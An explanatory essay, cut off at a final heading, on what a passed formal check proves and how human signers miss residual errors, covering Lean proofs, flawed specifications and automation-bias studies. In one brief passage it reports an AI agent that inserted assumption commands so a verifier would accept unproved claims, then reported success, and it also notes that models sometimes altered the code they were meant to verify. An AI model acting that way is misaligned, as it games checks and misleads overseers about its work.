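# How people review and answer for work that has already passed a formal check

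## What does a passed check prove, and what is left for the person who signs?

A formal check is a mechanical test of whether an output meets a set of explicit rules, called the specification. An output passes if the check finds no violation. AI systems now write software, schedules and mathematical proofs faster than anyone can read them, so formal checks do much of the reviewing that people used to do. In many settings, a person, the signer, still has to approve the output after it passes and before anyone uses it. What the signer can add depends on what the pass has established, which varies a good deal with the kind of check and the quality of its rules.

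### Finding an answer and checking it

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Suppose a program reports that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6, and also outputs the numbers −1 and 3. Anyone can confirm that 6 divides both 84 and 30, and that (−1)·84 + 3·30 = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide the left side of that equation, so it must divide 6 and can't be larger than 6. These checks prove that the answer is correct, regardless of how the program found it.

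*A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2013) uses this problem to introduce certifying algorithms, which return a witness along with each answer (here the −1 and the 3). A separate checker tests the witness. The checker is the only program the user has to trust, and it is usually far smaller than the solver. In LEDA, a widely used library of algorithms, the method for pairing up as many points of a network as possible takes 15 pages to describe and implement, while its checker takes one page.

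The gap between finding a solution and checking it is much wider in staff rostering. Assigning nurses to shifts is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. A program can check a finished roster by counting the nurses on each shift and subtracting clock times.

A solver that reports that a set of constraints can be met can print a solution for anyone to test. If it reports that no solution exists, or that its solution is the best possible, the user can't test the claim this way. Philipp (2026) points out in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* that the user then needs a certificate, which is a chain of reasoning in steps small enough to check one by one. For example, the four constraints "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y" and "not x or not y" can't all be met. If x were false, the first would force y to be true and the second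 would force it to be false, so x must be true. But then the third forces y to be true and the fourth forces it to be false. Each step names the constraints it uses, so the checker never has to search. The precaution is worth the trouble, because Philipp found four solvers, including the widely used z3, that sometimes wrongly report "no solution".

The largest recent case is the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians knew was true before they could explain why. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Anthropic's Claude, as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which software can check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, also finished a full machine check that day. On 22 November, according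 to Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the human-readable guide to the argument was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

### What a pass means for each kind of check

A check is sound if it never passes an output that breaks its rules. A sound check may still raise false alarms by rejecting good work. Spell-checkers and hospital drug alerts are not sound, and most controlled experiments on how people respond when a machine flags nothing used aids that can likewise miss errors.

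In the proof checker Lean, a small program called the kernel tests each step of a proof. A pass means that the formal statement follows from the system's axioms. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (Schiller, 2026) separates this from whether the checking software works and whether the formal statement is the one people had in mind. Schiller was answering a critic, Nielsen, who had noticed that a supposedly geometric condition inside the Riemann proof was defined as simply "true" and concluded that the proof was empty. Schiller confirmed the observation but rejected the conclusion, because a valid derivation stays valid when some intermediate steps are trivial. A bad final statement does far more damage, since *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) calls even a correct proof of one mathematically meaningless.

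A proof checker is software, and a soundness bug can make it accept an invalid proof. In July 2026 Lean's kernel accepted a bogus disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. The proof also passed a week-old version of a second, independent checker. de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces this to two unrelated bugs, one in each program. Lean's developers pushed a fix for theirs within an hour of the report. Lean has since added four more kernels, one of which comes with a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, given standard set theory. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, places most of the remaining risk in the compiler and runtime underneath that kernel. The Riemann proof went through several such checkers, so a soundness bug is now unlikely to be hiding an error in it.

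A program verifier checks code against a contract, which states what the code may assume about its inputs and what it must guarantee about its outputs. A pass means that the guarantee holds for every permitted input, even if there are infinitely many. How much a signer learns from a pass depends on the guarantee. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a project in which AI agents wrote a collection of security software and a verifier proved 49,280 separate claims about it. For some components, such as the hash functions, the verifier proved that the code computes the intended function. For every network protocol and every post-quantum encryption scheme, it proved only that the code is free of run-time errors such as overflows and out-of-bounds reads.

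Verifiers also depend on other software. Verus, which checks programs written in Rust, translates each program into queries for z3 and accepts the program if z3 returns "unsatisfiable" every time, so an error in z3 can produce a false pass. A pass can also come from tampering with what the verifier has to prove. In the security project, an agent that could not prove some claims inserted commands telling the verifier to assume them and then reported success, but a human reviewer caught it.

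A **constraint check** tests one finished output, such as a timetable or a roster, against each rule. A pass means that this output breaks none of the listed rules. It doesn't show whether a better output exists. The check itself can also be wrong, even though it is simple and should be easy to get right. When Alkassar and colleagues formally verified the one-page LEDA checker, they found that it never tested whether the chosen pairs were connected in the network.

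**Test suites.** A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with expected ones. A pass means that these cases came out as expected. Lahiri (2026) notes in *Intent Formalization* that tests cover finitely many inputs, while proofs cover all of them. In the security project, the encoder for the encryption scheme FrodoKEM packed two bits into each unit of data, which is correct for the scheme's smallest setting but wrong for the larger ones. The tests for the smallest setting passed, and only the tests for the larger settings exposed the fault. A test suite is therefore not a sound check of any rule that covers inputs it doesn't test.

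### Rule violations and residual errors

Let *U* be the set of outputs that the user would accept, and *S* the set of outputs that meet the specification. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem of AI-written code in roughly these terms. An output outside *S* is a rule violation, and a sound check removes every one. An output inside *S* but outside *U* is a residual error. It passes just as a good output does, and neither rerunning the check nor using a better checker on the same rules will catch it.

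No program can directly test whether something belongs in *U*, because only the user knows. Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. One user wants 1, 2, 3, 4, and another wants 1, 3, 4, with the repeated number removed entirely. Either reading can be written as a precise specification that a program can provably meet.

Residual errors have three sources.

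A *wrong rule* states something other than what its author meant. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) describes a task that called for pairs of numbers with no common factor above 1. An AI model wrote a rule that excluded only pairs of two even numbers, so it admitted 3 and 6. Some wrong rules are easy to notice. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) shows a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that accidentally allows zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false and no proof of it will pass. The dangerous wrong rules are those that a bad output can satisfy. The error can also be in the definitions that a rule depends on. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that an AI system recently formalized, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blog's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the ones for the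 sporadic groups.

A specification with a *missing rule* leaves out something the user cares about. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sorting program whose specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification. In the security project, the code for SSH, the standard protocol for secure remote login, combined two ingredients of the session keys in the wrong order. Every proof still passed because no rule specified the order. The error surfaced when the software tried to exchange encrypted data with an independent implementation.

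*A false assumption about the world* can spoil a result even if every rule is right. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) reports a test of two checkers on proofs about a model of a game. Both rejected all 12 invalid proofs, but neither caught any of the errors that the experimenters had planted in the model's rules, so a valid proof could still describe the wrong game. The assumption may also be about the system that runs the program. In kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, an AI agent looked for crashes by running a compression library, large parts of which had been proved correct in Lean, more than 105 million times. The proofs held up very well. The agent found no memory faults in the library's own code, and the two bugs it did find were in code that the proofs did not cover. One was a memory fault in Lean's runtime, which has to be correct for any proof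 about a running Lean program to hold. The other was in a file reader for which nobody had written any theorems, so it was a case of a missing rule rather than a false assumption.

### The night roster

Suppose an AI solver draws up the night roster for three hospital wards. Its hard rules, the ones no roster may break, require that every nurse has at least 11 hours' rest between shifts, that every ward has at least two nurses, and that every nurse holds a current registration. Six rested, registered nurses are available on Thursday, and the solver returns this:

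| Ward | Time since each nurse qualified |
|---|---|
| Orthopaedics | 12 years, 9 years |
| Surgical recovery | 15 years, 7 years |
| Acute medicine (the hardest ward) | 5 months, 3 months |

The roster satisfies every constraint it was checked against. An experienced ward manager would still refuse it immediately, because it leaves two newly qualified nurses to care for the sickest patients overnight with no senior colleague on the ward to ask.

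A solver that works correctly can still produce this roster. There are 90 ways to assign six nurses to three wards of two, and all 90 meet the rules. Six of them put the two new nurses together on acute medicine, so a solver that picked a passing roster at random would make this mistake about one time in fifteen. Swapping one of the new nurses with someone from orthopaedics would fix it, and the check would pass that roster too.

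In the example as described, the fault is a missing rule, because the specification has no rule about experience. The same roster could have other causes. A rule might be wrong, if the hospital requires a "senior" nurse on each ward but the software counts anyone above trainee grade as senior. Or the rules might be adequate as long as a night coordinator is stationed on acute medicine, but that post has been vacant since spring. The manager would see the same roster in each case, but the repair would be different.

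Once somebody has spotted the problem, the hospital can add a rule that every ward needs a nurse with two years' experience, and the check will catch the fault on every later night. In the security project, Philipp recommends turning faults into rule violations in this way wherever possible. People still have to review the work, because somebody has to recognise a fault before anyone can write a rule against it.

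The signer is there to judge whether the roster is one the hospital would want and whether the facts behind it still hold tonight. Recounting the rest hours adds almost nothing if the check is sound. Some signers approve the specification instead of each output. In Philipp's zero-trust system, humans review only the specifications, which the software then protects against changes by the AI agents that write the code. Philipp acknowledges that this can lock in a wrong specification, in which case all code that later passes the check will have the same mistake. Experiments can test whether careful readers find such mistakes.

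A ward manager who has approved thirty clean rosters may only skim the thirty-first. *Automation complacency* means monitoring an automated system less closely than the task requires. *Automation bias* means relying on a machine's output instead of finding and weighing the information oneself, as when the manager takes the pass as proof that the wards are safe and doesn't check who is working where. Either can lead to an *omission error*, in which the manager misses a fault because the machine did not flag it. If a patient is harmed that night, the manager may be blamed for having signed the roster. Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control.

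## Can a careful reader see what a formal check leaves out?

A signer can miss a residual error without being careless. In the roster example, the ward manager could refuse the roster because its fault was visible. Suppose the hospital had instead asked the manager to approve the rules before the solver produced a roster. Each rule is correct and sensible, so to object, the manager would have to think of a roster that satisfies all of them and is still dangerous. A manager who can't do that will miss the problem however hard they concentrate, and remedies for inattention won't help.

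### Judging what a rule allows

The most direct experiment on this ability uses temporal logic, a notation for rules about how things change over time. Engineers use it to constrain robots and other autonomous systems. Signal temporal logic, or STL, is a version with numerical quantities and time windows. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, quote a formula that an algorithm had learned from data, and they call it a simple case:

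φ = (φ₁ ∧ φ₂) ∨ (¬φ₁ ∧ φ₃), where φ₁ = G₄₇₀₋₄₉₁(z < 1.69), φ₂ = G₄₇₃₋₄₉₀(v ≥ 3.31) and φ₃ = F₄₇₃₋₄₉₁(y < 10.54)

G means "at every moment in the window" and F means "at some moment in the window". A system can satisfy the formula in two ways. In the first, z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to 491 (φ₁) and v stays at 3.31 or more from 473 to 490. In the second, z is at or above 1.69 at least once from 470 to 491 (not φ₁) and y is below 10.54 at least once from 473 to 491. It is easy to misread "not φ₁" as meaning that z is at or above 1.69 throughout the window.

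A reader who understands every symbol in a formal rule can still miss what the rule allows. Suppose a robot starts at home and has to fetch a flag and bring it back. The rule "at some moment the robot is at the flag, and at some moment it is at home" allows a plan in which the robot walks to the flag and stays there, because it was at home when it started. To notice this, a reader has to stop picturing the intended plan and look for others that satisfy the rule.

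Siu and colleagues gave 62 adults a task of this kind, based on a game of capture the flag played on a grid. Each participant judged 30 cases drawn at random from a pool of 60. Each case gave a starting position and an STL specification, and the participant had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win the game for the blue team. They could answer that the specification was valid, that it was invalid because no plan could meet it, or that it was invalid because some plans that met it would lose. The third answer describes a simple case of residual error. Participants saw some specifications as raw formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They received instructions and practice questions with feedback beforehand, and they earned $5 plus 67 cents for each correct answer, with a $25 bonus for the best scores.

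On average they got 13.6 of the 30 right (45%), with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

Participants mostly erred by accepting invalid specifications. They were right more often than wrong on valid specifications, but wrong more often than right on those that allowed blue to lose, and both differences were large (Cohen's *d* of 0.82 and −1.12). Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants looked for one winning plan and stopped once they had found it. Accepting an invalid specification is the worst mistake a signer can make, because signers are supposed to stop specifications that allow bad outcomes.

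Participants were not detectably more accurate with the English text than with the formulas, although they preferred the English. So unfamiliar symbols can't fully explain their mistakes. Longer and more deeply nested specifications were not detectably harder either, but all the specifications were short, at 17 to 49 symbols. Participants were almost equally confident whether they were right or wrong (*d* = 0.09), so an employer would have learned very little by asking a signer "are you sure?"

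The experiment doesn't fully separate ability from effort. Participants who stopped at the first winning plan were partly saving work, and a payment of 67 cents may not have been enough to get their full attention. Still, the 13 participants who knew formal methods well were very confident whether or not they were right, which suggests that they did not know there was more to look for. The task applies well to program verifiers and proof checkers, since the reader of any specification has to ask whether everything that meets it is acceptable. The numbers are less applicable because most participants were members of the public, the game was new to all of them, and real specifications are probably wrong less than half the time.

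### How much training helps

Participants who knew more about formal methods did somewhat better, with a rank correlation of 0.28 between familiarity and score. Siu and colleagues review older experiments with similar results. In the 1990s Vinter and colleagues tested computer scientists trained in Z, a notation for specifying software, and found that they carried habits from everyday language into their reasoning about it. They treated a rule as relevant because its words matched the case, even if it didn't apply. When a specification mentioned real things, they relied on what they knew about those things instead of on the logic. Years of experience predicted accuracy best, while short courses helped people to read specifications but not to interpret them correctly. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer later tested students taking a class on specification. The students answered correctly 89% of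 the time when they only had to recognise symbols, 79% on logical implications and 63% on incomplete operations.

In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues studied students and researchers who already knew linear temporal logic, a relative of STL without the numerical quantities. According to Siu and colleagues' summary, participants often misunderstood "finally" and "until", and they left "finally" and "globally" out of formulas or added them by accident. They made most of these mistakes when translating English into logic, and did well when translating logic into English.

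Translating a rule correctly is easier than judging it, so that second result offers only limited reassurance about signers, who mostly read specifications and seldom write them. In another part of the study, participants judged whether a particular sequence of events satisfied a formula. They did better than Siu's participants did at their task, but they had training, chose between two answers instead of three, and had to consider only one sequence at a time, whereas Siu's participants had to consider every plan that the rule allowed. Even so, when Siu and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found some sign of the same bias. Correct answers significantly outnumbered incorrect ones in all three rounds for sequences that satisfied the rule, but in only two rounds for sequences that broke it.

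Professionals have trouble with their own formulas too. For *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), a team with backgrounds in logic wrote STL formulas for dangerous driving situations from a safety standard for automated vehicles. They found a tool that shows which behaviours a formula accepts useful for uncovering gaps between what they had written and what they had meant.

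Lahiri gives an example of a gap that expert reviewers missed. GPT-4 had written a specification in Dafny, a language in which specifications sit next to the code, for a function that returns the elements two lists have in common. The specification required the result to contain only elements found in both lists, with no duplicates. The reviewers labelled it "strong", but an empty result always satisfies it, just as an empty list satisfied the sorting specification described earlier. Replacing a one-way implication with a two-way one fixes this by also requiring the result to contain every element the lists share.

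An automated test found the gap in the specification by taking inputs with known correct outputs, altering the outputs and counting how many of the altered ones the specification rejected. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the correct output is 2, 3, but the specification also accepts an empty list. Across all the specifications, the test found three wrong labels and two specifications that contradicted themselves because of copy-and-paste errors. The human reviewers had missed all five. The test succeeded because it tried one bad output after another, which Siu's participants seem not to have done.

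### When a machine writes the specification

AI models now write specifications as well as code, and the person who signs off may be the first person to read either. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three AI models 903 incorrect C programs that people had submitted to programming contests, each with its task description, without telling the models that the code was faulty. Each model wrote a specification for each program, and the verifier Frama-C checked the program against it. A faulty program should fail this check if the specification is faithful to the task.

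Of the 2,709 specifications, 185 let the faulty program pass, or about 7%.

| Model | Faulty programs that passed (of 903) | Misled specifications | Weak specifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83 (9.2%) | 48 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 69 (7.6%) | 36 | 33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 33 (3.7%) | 27 | 6 |

A *weak* specification is true of correct programs but too loose to expose the fault. A *misled* one describes what the faulty code does instead of what the task requires. Suppose a function should return the largest of three numbers, but the code compares only the first two. "The result is one of the three numbers" is weak because both the faulty code and a correct program satisfy it. "The result is the larger of the first two numbers" is misled, and a correct program would fail it when the third number is the largest.

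A signer needs different methods to catch weak and misled specifications. A weak specification contains nothing false, so the signer has to notice what is missing. A misled specification contains a false statement about the task, which a line-by-line comparison with the original request should reveal. Comparing it with the code would falsely reassure the signer, because the two agree. Of the 185 false passes, 111 were misled and 74 were weak. Wang and colleagues sorted them automatically by running tests, and the labels matched human judgement only moderately well. But the people who labelled 150 specifications by hand also found more misled than weak ones, 48 against 27.

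The 7% figure understates the problem, because few specifications passed even on correct programs (277 of 1,500, or 18%). At these rates, if half of all submitted programs were faulty, 27% of the programs that passed would be faulty. If one in ten were faulty, the share would be about 4%. Both pass rates were much higher on programs that were easier to verify. For programs with no branches or loops, 28% of specifications passed on faulty programs (60 of 216) and 60% passed on correct ones. Wang and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning mode, and stronger models have come out since, so current systems may do better. GPT-5.5 was the best of the three models at avoiding false passes.

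In one comparison, approval from an informal review was stronger evidence that a program was correct than a formal pass was. Wang and colleagues also tried HoarePrompt, a method in which a model traces a program's state in ordinary language and then gives a verdict. On a subset of 557 programs, GPT-5.5 approved 87.5% of the correct programs this way and 6.4% of the faulty ones, so correct programs were about 14 times as likely as faulty ones to be approved. With GPT-5.5's formal specifications, correct programs in the full set were only about 7 times as likely as faulty ones to pass. The fault lay in the specifications, not in Frama-C's proofs.

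A specification can be faulty because no input meets its assumptions. Its guarantee is then empty, and every program satisfies it. Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a specification like this in *Beyond Type-checking* to show that the usual tests can miss the fault. It accepted every correct output in their tests and rejected every incorrect one, but its input condition excluded 100% of the inputs the program was supposed to handle. Because they built the example deliberately, it isn't evidence of how often AI models make this mistake. A signer who reads only what the program guarantees would also miss the fault.

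Models stay closer to what people want when the code is correct and the request includes the intended behaviour. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) asked models to add whatever a verifier needed to prove 303 C functions correct. Only 31.4% of the functions verified, but the models preserved the intended behaviour in 92% of the input conditions and output guarantees, and the behaviour of the source code in 91% of cases. In the other 9%, the model had changed the program it was supposed to prove correct, so a signer also has to confirm that the verified code is still the code somebody asked for.

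### The Yang–Mills review

The fullest recent account of people working on a machine-checked result comes from physics. In autumn 2026 OpenAI approached a group of physicists with a proof, written in Lean, that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions. Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and physicists had used it for decades without a proof that it is mathematically well defined. Michael Douglas, David Gross, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov formed a committee to review the claim.

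The committee left the validity of the proof to the computer. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, a statement issued on 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said they were checking that the definitions and problem statements in the Lean code matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and that the formal version agreed with the informal treatment. In a later statement with the same title, issued on 25 November, they described the hard question as "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

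The committee found that the theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee then wrote stronger tests of its own, and the submission passed them.

The statement does not specify what was missing, but an earlier result shows how such a gap could arise. Physicists have lists of axioms that any acceptable quantum field theory should satisfy. In *Formalization of QFT*, Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (2026) proved in Lean that the free bosonic theory in four dimensions satisfies one such list, the Glimm–Jaffe axioms. Particles in a free theory don't interact, so it is far simpler than Yang–Mills theory. A theorem that *some* four-dimensional theory satisfies those axioms would therefore be true and checkable but almost no help with Yang–Mills. Only someone who knows what makes Yang–Mills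 theory different can tell which further conditions the theorem needs.

The committee also concluded that OpenAI had not properly acknowledged the earlier work on which the construction rests. Formally checking a stronger theorem could not have exposed this fault, because credit has no bearing on whether the mathematics is right.

This work took five senior researchers several weeks. Lausson (2026), in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*, reported on 5 November that mathematicians were pressing for publication, and that the committee planned to release the Lean proof first and a further 1,147 pages later. On 25 November the committee gave in and released everything it still held, marking each item as unassessed. It also said the episode had convinced it that checking before release was valuable. That seems right for this submission, since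 a reader who relied only on the Lean check would have accepted a theorem weaker than the one announced. But we can't infer from one successful review how often such committees catch problems, because nobody knows what they overlook.

### What the signer needs to know

The committee's members knew the physics, so they could say what the theorem ought to establish. It also helped that at least one of them knew the notation, since Douglas had co-written the Lean formalization of the free theory a few months earlier. Siu's experiment mainly tested knowledge of notation, which helped only modestly. None of the studies described here tested subject knowledge by giving readers a specification from their own field, so the case for it rests on examples like this one.

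The committee also worked differently from Siu's participants. It wrote down what a satisfactory theorem would have to imply and tested the submission against that, where the participants had only a finished specification and the question of whether it was valid. I would expect the committee's way to suit most signers better, because

 it replaces the question "does this look right?", which people tend to answer with yes, with a search for something bad that would pass. A ward manager needs no temporal logic to carry out that search. Asked for the worst roster that the rules permit, an experienced manager might well put the two newest nurses together on acute medicine within a minute. The manager does need someone, or some tool, to confirm that the rules really permit it, and concrete cases seem to help: in a small study that Lahiri describes, 15 professional developers judged AI-written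 code correctly about twice as often when they could first approve or reject example tests.

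## Do people miss more errors when a machine has found nothing wrong?

Siu's participants misjudged specifications without seeing a machine's verdict, whereas a signer reads the work knowing that it has passed. To test whether that knowledge makes people miss more faults, an experimenter has to give the same faulty work to people with no automated aid and to people whose aid has missed the fault, then compare their detection rates (the share of the faults present that a person finds). Showing that people with an aid find fewer unflagged faults than flagged ones isn't enough, because the faults that a machine misses may be hard for everybody to find.

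Few researchers have tested this experimentally, and most of them work in medicine. Research on computerised advice has focused on how doctors respond to a recommendation or an alarm. *MDEF-AI*, a proposal for evaluating AI that supports clinical decisions, calls the response to a missing alert "almost entirely overlooked".

### A dangerous prescription with no alert

The largest of these experiments concerns hospital prescribing. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, gave 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree a simulated prescribing system and nine invented patients. For each patient, they read a short history and entered a list of three or eight medicines. One medicine on each list was dangerous for that patient, and students were told to leave out any such medicine. A pharmacist rated one of the nine errors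 as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant. Throughout the experiment, students could consult a standard drug reference that contained the information they needed to find each error.

Lyell and colleagues gave each student three patients with no alerts, three with alerts that flagged only the dangerous medicine, and three with alerts that missed the dangerous medicine and flagged a safe one. They randomised which patients had which kind of alert.

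The students missed the dangerous medicine in 49.1% of cases when they worked without alerts, 8.3% when the system alerted them correctly, and 77.8% when the system missed the error. The gap between working without alerts and working with a system that missed the error was about as wide for long lists (48.3% against 75.0%) as for short ones (45.8% against 79.2%), and it persisted when the software interrupted the students with another task.

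Lyell and colleagues had told the students that the alerts were "highly accurate, but occasionally have been incorrect" and had told them to always double-check with the drug reference. This warning wasn't enough, though calling the alerts "highly accurate" may have encouraged the trust that the rest of the warning was meant to limit.

The failing system always raised one false alarm, however, which makes the result harder to apply to a clean pass. Students often obeyed the false alarm, leaving out the safe medicine in 64.3% of these cases, compared with 7.4% of the cases without alerts. Every list held exactly one real error, so a student who had just dealt with a flagged medicine could easily have concluded that the problem was solved. A clean pass includes no false alarm. Some of the 29-point gap may therefore come from the false alarm rather than the missing correct alert, and the study's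 design can't separate the two effects.

The participants were also beginners, and only seven had any training in electronic prescribing. No patient was at risk. They missed half of the errors even when they knew that no machine was checking the prescriptions. Experienced prescribers would presumably catch more errors unaided, but it is unclear whether their detection rate would fall as much when a machine had found nothing wrong.

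### Whether skill protects the reader

An experiment on spell-checkers suggests that using one may harm strong readers' editing more than weak readers'. In 2005 Galletta and colleagues asked 65 students to edit a business letter in Microsoft Word, 37 with the spelling and grammar checker on and 28 with it off. The letter contained five errors that the checker flagged, five correct passages that it also flagged, and five errors that it missed. The team divided the students into strong and weak readers by their university admission test scores.

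Without the checker, the strong readers were much better than the weak ones at finding the errors it missed. The strong readers left about twice as many of those errors in the letter when the checker was on, and did no better than the weak readers, whose performance fell much less.

Galletta's team put this down to laziness or overreliance. Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021), in *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools*, offer an explanation that places less blame on the reader. In their account, a strong reader who doubts a word sees no flag and decides the word is correct. A weak reader would never have noticed the word, so the missing flag harms only strong readers. Gadala and colleagues cite a later analysis of mammogram reading with the same pattern, in which a detection aid made stronger readers less sensitive to difficult cancers but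 did not reduce weaker readers' sensitivity to them. This is an uncomfortable finding for organisations because they usually choose signers for their expertise.

The comparison involves only 33 strong readers. Different people used the two versions, and each person had only five unflagged errors to find in a single letter. Gadala and colleagues later tested 47 people with a simulated spell-checker, but everyone had the tool, so their experiment isn't a replication. It compared two settings that made the same total number of mistakes. One setting's mistakes were mostly false alarms, where it flagged correct words, and the other's were mostly misspellings it failed to flag. On easy passages, the stronger editors left 30% fewer errors with the setting that flagged more, so for them an unflagged error seems to have done more damage than a false alarm. On difficult passages, the setting made almost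 no difference to them.

### Cancers that the software did not mark

The evidence on trained professionals comes from radiology, where software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms sometimes fails to mark a cancer. In 2004 Alberdi and colleagues gave mammograms to two groups of readers, one with such software and one without. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) report in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* that in this study, when the software had missed a cancer, readers using it indicated cancer 21% of the time, compared with 46% for readers without it. Because the two groups were different people, differences in ability could explain part of the gap.

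Bernstein and colleagues avoided that problem by testing the same six radiologists repeatedly. The radiologists read 90 chest X-rays, half of which showed lung cancer, in four sessions at least a month apart, and decided for each patient whether to order a follow-up scan. They had no AI in the first session. In the other three, the word "Normal" or "Abnormal" appeared on each image and an experimenter read it aloud. The radiologists believed these results came from commercial AI programs, but one of the researchers had chosen them and had deliberately made 12 of the 90 wrong, including four cancers labelled "Normal".

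In one of the three AI sessions, the radiologists were told that the AI's result would be kept in the patient's file, and in another that it would be deleted. In the third, they were told it would be kept, and a box also marked the suspicious area on every image labelled "Abnormal". The radiologists missed the four mislabelled cancers 2.7% of the time without AI, 33.0% when the result would be kept, 26.7% when it would be deleted, and 20.7% when it would be kept and boxes were shown.

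These percentages are less exact than they look. Bernstein and colleagues excluded data from one radiologist who saw through the cover story, which left five people reading four images, or 20 readings in each session. The percentages are estimates from a statistical model, so 2.7% corresponds to about half a missed cancer and 33.0% to six or seven. The rise is still too large to dismiss as noise, since the model's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4% to 16.0% without AI and from 21.5% to 46.9% in the session where the result was kept. The session without AI always came first, but practice ought to have reduced misses in the later sessions.

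The differences among the AI sessions are much weaker evidence. Chance could easily explain the gap between keeping and deleting the result (*p* = 0.13). Keeping it did raise the rate of unnecessary follow-up scans on images wrongly labelled "Abnormal", from 80.5% to 86.0%, and Bernstein and colleagues suggest that radiologists are reluctant to disagree with a machine when the disagreement will be on record. The effect of the boxes is harder to explain, because none of the four mislabelled cancers had a box in any session, so the boxes can't have directly helped anybody see them. Bernstein and colleagues propose that the boxes may have saved radiologists effort on other images, leaving them more for these four. The session with boxes also always came last, so the order of the sessions may have contributed.

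*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent experiment that used the real mistakes of a commercial AI product. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 mammograms without help. Six weeks later, they judged the same 60 with the AI marking suspicious regions. The researchers had picked the set to include 14 cancers that the AI failed to mark. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% (about ten cancers) without the AI to 39% (five or six) with it.

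The set also included 14 healthy women whose images the AI had wrongly marked. The readers correctly cleared 39% of these women with the AI and 21% without it. So in the second round they recalled fewer women both where the AI had missed a cancer and where it had marked harmless tissue. A general reluctance to recall anyone in that round would produce both changes, even if the missing mark had no effect of its own.

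Some evidence counts against that reading. The AI gave each mark a suspicion score out of 100, and a low score may have been reassuring. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news report on the experiment, describes a healthy woman whose marks scored between 10 and 35. Six of the ten readers had picked out something suspicious on her images when working alone, but only two did so with the AI. The eye-tracking results are also evidence against that reading. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the readers' eye movements changed only on images where the AI was wrong, and a general change of habit should have shown up on other images too.

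The experiment has other limits. Nearly half of the AI's results were wrong, far more than a reader would see in a clinic. It tested only one company's product, and the readers had little experience of working with AI. Sánchez (2026) therefore classes the result as a "signal" in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. The review uses that term for a finding that rests on a single study or on a design open to other explanations.

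The table compares the detection rates. Its last column covers the faults that people would have found alone, and shows the share of those faults that they missed when the aid missed them too.

| Experiment | People | Found with no aid | Found when the aid missed the fault | Share of finds lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyell and colleagues, prescribing | 120 medical students | 51% | 22% | 56% |
| Galletta and colleagues, editing | 65 students | – | strong readers left about twice as many errors | – |
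| Alberdi and colleagues, mammograms | two groups of readers | 46% | 21% | 54% |
| Taib and colleagues, mammograms | 10 screening readers | 71% | 39% | 45% |
| Bernstein and colleagues, chest X-rays, AI result kept | 5 radiologists | 97% | 67% | 31% |
| Same, AI result deleted | the same 5 | 97% | 73% | 25% |
| Same, AI result kept and boxes shown | the same 5 | 97% | 79% | 18% |

The sizes of the effects aren't strictly comparable, since the tasks differed in difficulty and the experimenters chose the faults, but the direction is the same in every row. Laboratory experiments with untrained volunteers found the same pattern. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) describes earlier experiments by Kunar's group in which people who had learned to spot simulated cancers missed more of them when the software failed than when they had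 never had any software.

### Why a good average can hide the effect

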